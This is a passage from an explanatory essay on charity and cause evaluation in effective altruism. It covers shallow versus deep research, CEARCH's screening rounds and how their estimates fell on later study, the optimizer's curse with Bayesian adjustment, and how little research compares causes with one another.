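Sempere was unusually open about his error rate. By his own count, his earlier review of 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. His evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. At those rates, between one and four of the twelve new reviews would contain a significant error, and the one on ALLFED certainly did. He advised readers not to use the new reviews for real decisions as they stood.

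### What the post was for

Aird asked Sempere what the evaluations were for. Charity evaluators traditionally advise people who give modest sums, but longtermist organizations were less short of money than other charities, and small donors could leave the choice to a specialist fund. Sempere had rarely discussed whether the organizations could use more money. Sempere answered that he mainly wanted to see whether this kind of evaluation was possible, to learn about the field, and to show what QURI could do. He was happy for small donors or job seekers to use the reviews, but had not written them for either group.

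He also suggested that a better version of the evaluations, costing $5,000 to $10,000 in research, would be worth paying for if it improved a $50,000 donation by more than 10 to 20 percent, which he thought plausible. For a $1 million donation, an improvement of 0.5 to 1 percent would be enough.

Gooen defended imperfect evaluations because nobody could do the ideal amount of work, which would be a thorough review of every organization for every kind of reader. He thought evaluators therefore need "messy shortcuts" that capture much of the benefit, and that an evaluation made for donors would usually help job seekers and the organizations themselves too. He was most interested in talent and in large allocations of money. For example, a review of one small nonprofit might eventually lead donors to spend $200 million on similar work. He accepted that an evaluation could upset people or contain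 falsehoods, and counted on commenters to contribute new ideas.

The comments improved on several reviews. Sempere was surprised by how small FHI's biosecurity team was. David Manheim, a contractor for the team, explained that it also worked with students, fellows, outside collaborators and recent hires who did not appear on its website. Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities gave a detailed count of its longtermist staff. But comments are a biased sample. When two former fellows praised the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gooen noted that people with bad experiences might keep quiet to avoid giving offense. Public correction also works best for organizations that notice the review and have time to answer, and readers may believe the first version in the meantime.

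### The 2023 discussion

Two years later, longtermism still had no equivalent of GiveWell, and Eevee (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* Larks, who had stopped writing the annual comparison of AI safety organizations, replied that the comparison had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people it helped. A few readers had told Larks that they benefited, sometimes years afterwards.

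Gooen listed several causes for the lack of evaluation. A handful of funders supplied most of the money, so few small donors needed advice, and no large group of donors wanted to pay for evaluation. Capable people preferred to make grants or work in the field directly. Longtermists were also friendly with one another, which discouraged candor, and they disagreed about basic questions, especially on AI. Sempere largely agreed and added that it had been a mistake not to invest more in evaluation seven years earlier.

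Others in the discussion that Eevee started argued over whether longtermist work gives any feedback. Jeff Kaufman, who worked on detecting new pandemics early, said that his team could test intermediate steps, such as how well it recognized known viruses in genetic sequencing data. A commenter, CEvans, agreed but replied that such tests do not measure how much the team lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Estimating that requires guessing which pathogen will cause the next great pandemic and how much early warning would help. Evaluators may therefore be able to compare two virus detection projects with each other, but not with a project on AI.

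Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought rough numbers could bridge that gap, and offered a common unit of the kind Sempere had lacked. A "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. Larsen guessed that a campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI had a 4 percent chance of success and would, if it succeeded, lower the risk by one percentage point:

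0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 = 400 microdooms

For a year's work by an average researcher from the MATS training program, he assumed that about 3,000 researcher-years had solved 1 percent of the technical problem of aligning AI, and that a full solution would be half of what humanity needs:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.7 microdooms

Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours' work on each could narrow the uncertainty considerably. One figure covers a whole campaign and the other covers one person's year, so a donor would also need to know the costs. Larsen also mentioned that a badly designed law might raise the risk by five percentage points, which would turn a gain of 400 microdooms into a loss of 2,000. CEvans thought numbers like these could clarify a grantmaker's own reasoning but would mislead less informed donors.

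Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was a partial exception. Its staff said they were developing methods for areas such as climate change and nuclear risk. One of them, Tom Barnes, placed their approach between rules of thumb and GiveWell's full models.

### The yearly shallow reviews

The word "shallow" caught on in AI safety for a different kind of document. Since 2023, a yearly "shallow review" has listed the main lines of technical research in the field. The third edition, by Arb Research, covers the year to November 30, 2025, and has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Coefficient Giving funded it, and Gooen and QURI built its website.

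The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They gathered more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, conferences and social media, used language models to help filter and sort them, and then went through the results by hand. Each entry describes a research agenda, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and typically explains how the work might reduce risk, who does it, who funds it and what critics have said. Ten of the team's friends read the draft, which was about 80 pages long, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

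Arb Research's review helps readers find research and people to ask, a much easier task than Sempere's. It does not estimate cost-effectiveness or rank the agendas. It leaves out policy, misuse and several other subjects, and uses only public information. The team admits that the review mostly captures work that is already easy to write papers about, and warns that a paper or researcher missing from it may still be important. A commenter from one of the research groups in the review reported that the group's entry gave made-up titles to three real links and cited a critique that did not seem to exist. The team estimates that the field is growing by about 20 percent a year, and expects that a list this detailed will eventually be impractical to compile by hand, even with help from language models.

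## What the difference between shallow and deep implies for priorities

A funder with a small staff can look at many causes briefly or study a few in depth. In September 2013, GiveWell explained that GiveWell Labs staff looked for the information most likely to change their views per hour of research. They accepted that this would leave many questions open, as long as the research improved their choice of causes.

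The first hours on an unfamiliar subject usually teach the most. After Berger's study of efforts to improve medical research, GiveWell estimated that it takes about 20 hours to get a sense of a field. Three months of full-time study is about 500 hours:

500 ÷ 20 = 25

A deeper study of 500 hours takes as long as 25 shallow ones of 20 hours each. According to GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013), the notes of a staff meeting in May, GiveWell Labs had a list of about 100 causes. One person could cover them all with shallow studies in about a year, but would need 25 years to cover them with deeper ones.

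A week later, GiveWell's staff discussed an even quicker "super shallow" look, with 10 to 12 hours and two expert conversations. They would choose subjects on which two conversations could change their minds, which counted against HIV/AIDS because they already knew a lot about it. Some worried they would make the same arbitrary decisions as before, "only with more certainty". They agreed that the choice of experts mattered most.

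Information can also change a funder's views without changing its actions. If the funder plans to study every cause above 10x, an hour of research that moves an estimate from 300x to 3,000x doesn't change the plan, but an hour that moves another estimate from 8x to 12x adds a cause to it.

### Screening in rounds

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), a small research group, divided this kind of search into three rounds, which its founder, Joel Tan, described in *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)* (2022). Each cause gets one week of desk research. If its estimated multiple of GiveWell is then at least 10x, it gets two more weeks, including expert interviews. If the estimate is still at least 10x, it gets another four weeks, during which CEARCH may commission surveys or models.

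Suppose that 20 of 100 causes pass the first threshold and 10 pass the second:

(100 × 1) + (20 × 2) + (10 × 4) = 180 weeks

Putting all 100 causes through every round would take 700 weeks. The time saved depends on how many causes pass. CEARCH's table of results has 24 entries, 10 of them at 10x or higher. If 40 of the 100 causes passed the first threshold and 20 passed the second, the work would take 260 weeks.

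Even the first round is slow. One reader, David Mears, calculated that CEARCH would need 20 researchers to screen 1,000 causes a year. Tan had hoped to spend no more than a day on each cause, but that was too little time to do the reading, build and check a calculation, and write a report. Limiting the round to one week per cause already meant doing without interviews.

To estimate the value of work on a cause, CEARCH multiplies five quantities and adds up the results for each benefit and cost:

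value = t × Σ (p × m × s × c)

Here *t* is the share of the problem that a given sum would solve, *p* the probability of the benefit or cost, *m* its moral weight for each person, *s* the number of people affected, and *c* how long it lasts. Tan set the threshold well above 1x because he expected shallow research to overestimate. He thought that if a cause looked weak despite this bias, time was better spent on the next one.

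CEARCH did not apply the threshold mechanically. Nineteen of the 24 entries stayed at the shallow stage, including five at 10x or more, one of which, limiting nuclear arsenals, was at 5,000x. A small team may reasonably pass over such a cause because it doubts the figure or lacks expertise, but its choices then depend on more than the estimates.

### What happened to the estimates

CEARCH took high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes through all three rounds. It looked mainly at campaigns to persuade governments to tax salt and sugary drinks.

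| Cause | Shallow | Intermediate | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | about 300x | about 80x | about 30x |
| Diabetes | about 1,000x | about 20x | about 50x |

In its shallow report on hypertension, CEARCH had warned that the figure might fall by one or two orders of magnitude. It fell to 80x in CEARCH's intermediate report and to 30x in Tan's (2023) *Deep Report on Hypertension*. However, the shallow report evaluated only a salt tax, while the later ones added measures such as food labels and compulsory changes to recipes.

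According to Tan, the hypertension estimate first dropped because CEARCH allowed for the possibility that governments would have acted later anyway, lowered the campaign's chance of success, assumed higher costs, and discounted studies that might exaggerate the effects. For diabetes, *Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* (Tan, 2023) had given a one-year campaign a 55 percent chance of success, which a reader, Charles Dillon, found implausible. The deep report put the chance at 9 percent and lowered the expected cut in consumption from 20 to 12 percent. Together, those changes reduce the expected health gain about tenfold.

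Tan also offered a more general explanation. A more detailed calculation divides a plan into more steps that can fail, and though it also includes more side benefits, these are usually smaller. GiveWell's *Community Salt Substitution for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* (2021) likewise noted that its estimates tend to fall as staff learn more.

Another reader, Wayne Chang, doubted that CEARCH's figures were comparable with GiveWell's. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns against lead paint, seemed at least as promising to him as soda taxes, yet estimates put it at no more than about 10x. He asked what explained the remaining factor of 100. He suspected that CEARCH had credited campaigners with decades of benefits from taxes that governments would soon have passed anyway, and thought they should be credited with less than ten years.

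Tan agreed that the shallow report had left this out. But CEARCH later estimated that a given country has only about a 1 percent chance each year of introducing such a tax, which implies an average wait of about a century. Chang's ten years looks too short for a typical country, though campaigners would presumably choose countries where a tax was already more likely. His broader objection still holds. The shallow hypertension figure also depended heavily on treating government money as much less valuable than charitable money. CEARCH thought that without that assumption, the campaign would be only about ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

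An omission of this kind inflates every estimate that shares it, whereas random error raises some estimates and lowers others. CEARCH's results do not distinguish between the two, because it restudied only causes with high scores. Even if its shallow estimates were right on average, the highest would tend to fall when restudied.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer’s curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The top-ranked option probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated, so whoever picks it should expect some disappointment. In the paper's simplest example, which the forum article *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero. The problem gets worse with more options, and with 100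 the highest estimate would average about 2.5.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a judgment of how good such options usually are. Karnofsky made a similar case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. To handle such cases, the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, then 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant gets 3.97 and the second 4.70.

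For charities, Karnofsky proposed weighting the estimate and the prior by how precise each is. Dario Amodei, later one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on AI, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Cost-effectiveness varies by factors of ten, so it is convenient to use a log10 scale, on which 1x is 0, 10x is 1 and 100x is 2. If the prior is centered on 1x, the adjusted value on this scale is the estimate multiplied by a weight:

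weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of causes lie between 0.3x and 3x. A shallow study finds 100x with an error of 1.0, and a deep study of another cause finds 30x with an error of 0.5:

- Shallow: 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1.00) = 0.2, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or about 2.5x.
- Deep: 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and 0.5 × 1.48 = 0.74, or about 5.5x.

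The cause with the lower raw estimate comes out more than twice as good. These figures are medians. The averages, which matter more to a donor who wants the highest expected value, are about 4.3x and 7.6x. Multiplying five independent guesses that are each typically off by a factor of 2.8 is enough to produce an error of 1.0.

The result also depends on the prior. Karnofsky acknowledged that it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. Tan pointed out that global health interventions differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 10,000. If 95 percent of causes fall within a range that wide, the prior's standard deviation is about 1, and the two adjusted medians become 10x and 15x. If the standard deviation is above about 1.4, the adjusted shallow estimate is the higher of the two.

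Karnofsky concluded, more radically, that an extravagant estimate can be worth less than a modest one. Suppose, now on an ordinary scale, that the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that an estimate of X has an error just as large as X. Its adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 is worth about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 about 0.01. This result depends on the bell-curve prior, under which enormous true values are practically impossible. If a few causes really are thousands of times better than GiveWell's charities, as Tan thought possible, the formula would discount them as heavily as the false claims.

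Raw estimates of unequal depth should not be ranked together, even though nobody knows the right prior for causes in general. CEARCH's table lists the depth of research beside each figure, but a donor who sorted it by cost-effectiveness would still rank nuclear arsenals, researched for one week, far above hypertension, researched for seven. With the first prior above and the same errors, the 5,000x and 30x estimates both shrink to a median of about 5.5x.

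A researcher deciding what to study next can reasonably rank causes in a different order. Another month's work is likely to change a shallow estimate more than a deep one, so a cause that looks mediocre after adjustment may still be the best one to spend that month on.

### Good causes that fail the first round

Researchers lose a few weeks when a weak cause passes the first threshold, and they usually discover the mistake, but if a strong cause fails, they stop looking and may never find out. If shallow estimates are right on average but have the error of 1.0 used above, a cause truly worth 30x will fall below a 10x threshold about 32 percent of the time. An upward bias would make such failures rarer but would also let more weak causes through.

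Researchers can also reject a cause because they looked at the wrong solution. Tan explained that a shallow round leaves no time to compare every intervention, so he picked whichever seemed most effective at first glance. For nuclear war, he began with lobbying for complete disarmament, which came out at 0.4x. Limiting arsenals later came out at 5,000x. The second figure may be far too high, but the first was a poor guide to the value of working on nuclear war.

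A later round can raise an estimate, as happened with diabetes. The final estimate in *Deep Report on Diabetes* (Tan, 2023) was about seven times the intermediate one, as a reader, Vasco Grilo, noticed. CEARCH has since lowered it to 50x, which is still more than double the intermediate estimate. Tan explained that CEARCH had identified the countries where a campaign would do the most good, and estimated that the best were about seven times as cost-effective as the average. It had also switched to the costs of small local charities, which pay lower salaries. Comparing countries takes too long for the earlier rounds, but an adjustment that large could be enough to make a rejected cause worth pursuing. In CEARCH's table, diets low in fruit and vegetables stopped at 3x, and the same factor would raise them to 21x.

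GiveWell reversed one of its early rejections. In February 2021, it looked at replacing ordinary table salt with a version that contains potassium, which lowers blood pressure. It initially estimated that the program fell below its funding threshold of about ten times the value of giving people cash, and decided not to prioritize further work. GiveWell's *Dietary Salt Modification for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) put a related program at about 14 times cash. By then, a large Chinese trial had found that the substitute cut cardiovascular deaths by 13 percent among people at high risk. GiveWell was also considering a cheaper program of public education, advocacy and support for the salt industry, at about 8 cents per person per year. According to Tan, it then granted $700,000 to the nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives for salt reduction in China.

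The 2021 decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and GiveWell had said it would update its conclusions when the trial was published. A funder that records why it rejected a cause, and what would change its mind, can correct some of these errors with little effort. It could also put a random sample of rejected causes through the later rounds to find out how common these errors are.

### What is easy to learn and measure

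A rule based on information per hour favors causes with willing experts, good data and short chains of cause and effect. An hour studying a disease with published death rates will usually teach a researcher more than an hour studying the long-term effects of a political reform. The researcher may then give the disease higher priority because it was easier to study.

The same bias can affect a single estimate. MathiasKB, a reader of the shallow diabetes report, noted that many public health policies have benefits that are easy to count and costs that are not. A soda tax, for example, limits people's freedom to buy what they like. CEARCH tried to include this cost in the deep round by surveying 16 people, mainly through the Effective Altruism Forum, and at first found that it reduced the program's value by only 0.001 percent.

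Even a deep report can be shallow on the subjects that are hardest to measure, such as the freedom people lose under a tax on sugary drinks. Daniel Filan, another reader, found that CEARCH had compared this loss with the whole burden of diabetes, when it should have used the small part that the tax would prevent. Tan agreed that this was almost certainly a mistake. A commenter called MHR calculated from the report's numbers that a worldwide ban on sugary drinks would do harm equivalent to losing 8.1 million years of healthy life annually and save only about 3.5 million. Tan replied that the calculation left out the large benefits for heart disease, and that a tax takes away little freedom because people can still buy most of the drinks they want. CEARCH now puts the loss at 0.4 percent of the health benefit, but that figure depends on an assumed curve relating purchases to freedom, which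 Filan thought far too favorable to the tax.

### Whether to publish shallow reports

Tan wrote in his April 2023 reply to Chang that he had come to think publishing shallow reports probably wasn't useful. CEARCH wrote them to decide what to study next, and outsiders could take the numbers too literally. Ten years earlier, GiveWell's staff had considered keeping their "super shallow" write-ups internal.

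Much of the case for openness comes from CEARCH's own reports. Dillon questioned the 55 percent chance of success long before the deep report cut it to 9 percent, and Filan found an error that remained after seven weeks of research. Sempere's readers corrected several of his reviews. Karnofsky argued in his 2011 post that if donors simply follow the highest estimate, charities have a strong incentive to advertise a promising theory and keep quiet about details that might lower their estimate.

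Publishing is worth the risk if the main figure is hard to misuse. The shallow diabetes report estimated that soda taxes were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as a top charity, although Tan did not take that figure literally. A range, or an estimate adjusted for its depth, would have been closer to what he believed and still exposed the calculation to criticism. CEARCH's table is a partial compromise, since about half of its shallow entries link to a spreadsheet instead of a written report, so critics can check the numbers.

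### How little research compares causes

Few people in effective altruism now do this kind of broad comparison. By a rough estimate from 2025, ten of the movement's main organizations had the equivalent of about 222 full-time staff working on priorities. About 198 of them, or 89 percent, compared projects within a single cause. Fewer than 20 compared causes, most of them at one Oxford institute, and only about four compared individual projects across causes. The count leaves out CEARCH and other small groups and includes many grantmakers whose job is to choose within one field.

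Specialists can make more precise comparisons within a field than across fields because many uncertainties cancel out. They can compare two campaigns for better treatment of chickens without deciding how much a chicken's suffering matters relative to a person's, but comparing chicken welfare work with malaria prevention depends heavily on that judgment. A funder that divides its budget between the two has already made the judgment implicitly, and avoiding research on the comparison does not make the judgment more accurate.

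Language models may make broad searches faster, as Coefficient Giving's tool for drafting calculations suggests. If CEARCH's first round took a day instead of a week, the 180 weeks in the earlier example would fall to 100. Researchers could use the time saved to screen more causes, but the highest estimate would then probably be more inflated by luck. Among 1,000 equally good options, the highest estimate is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.5 among 100. The causes at the top of a longer list would therefore need even more careful study before anyone funded them.
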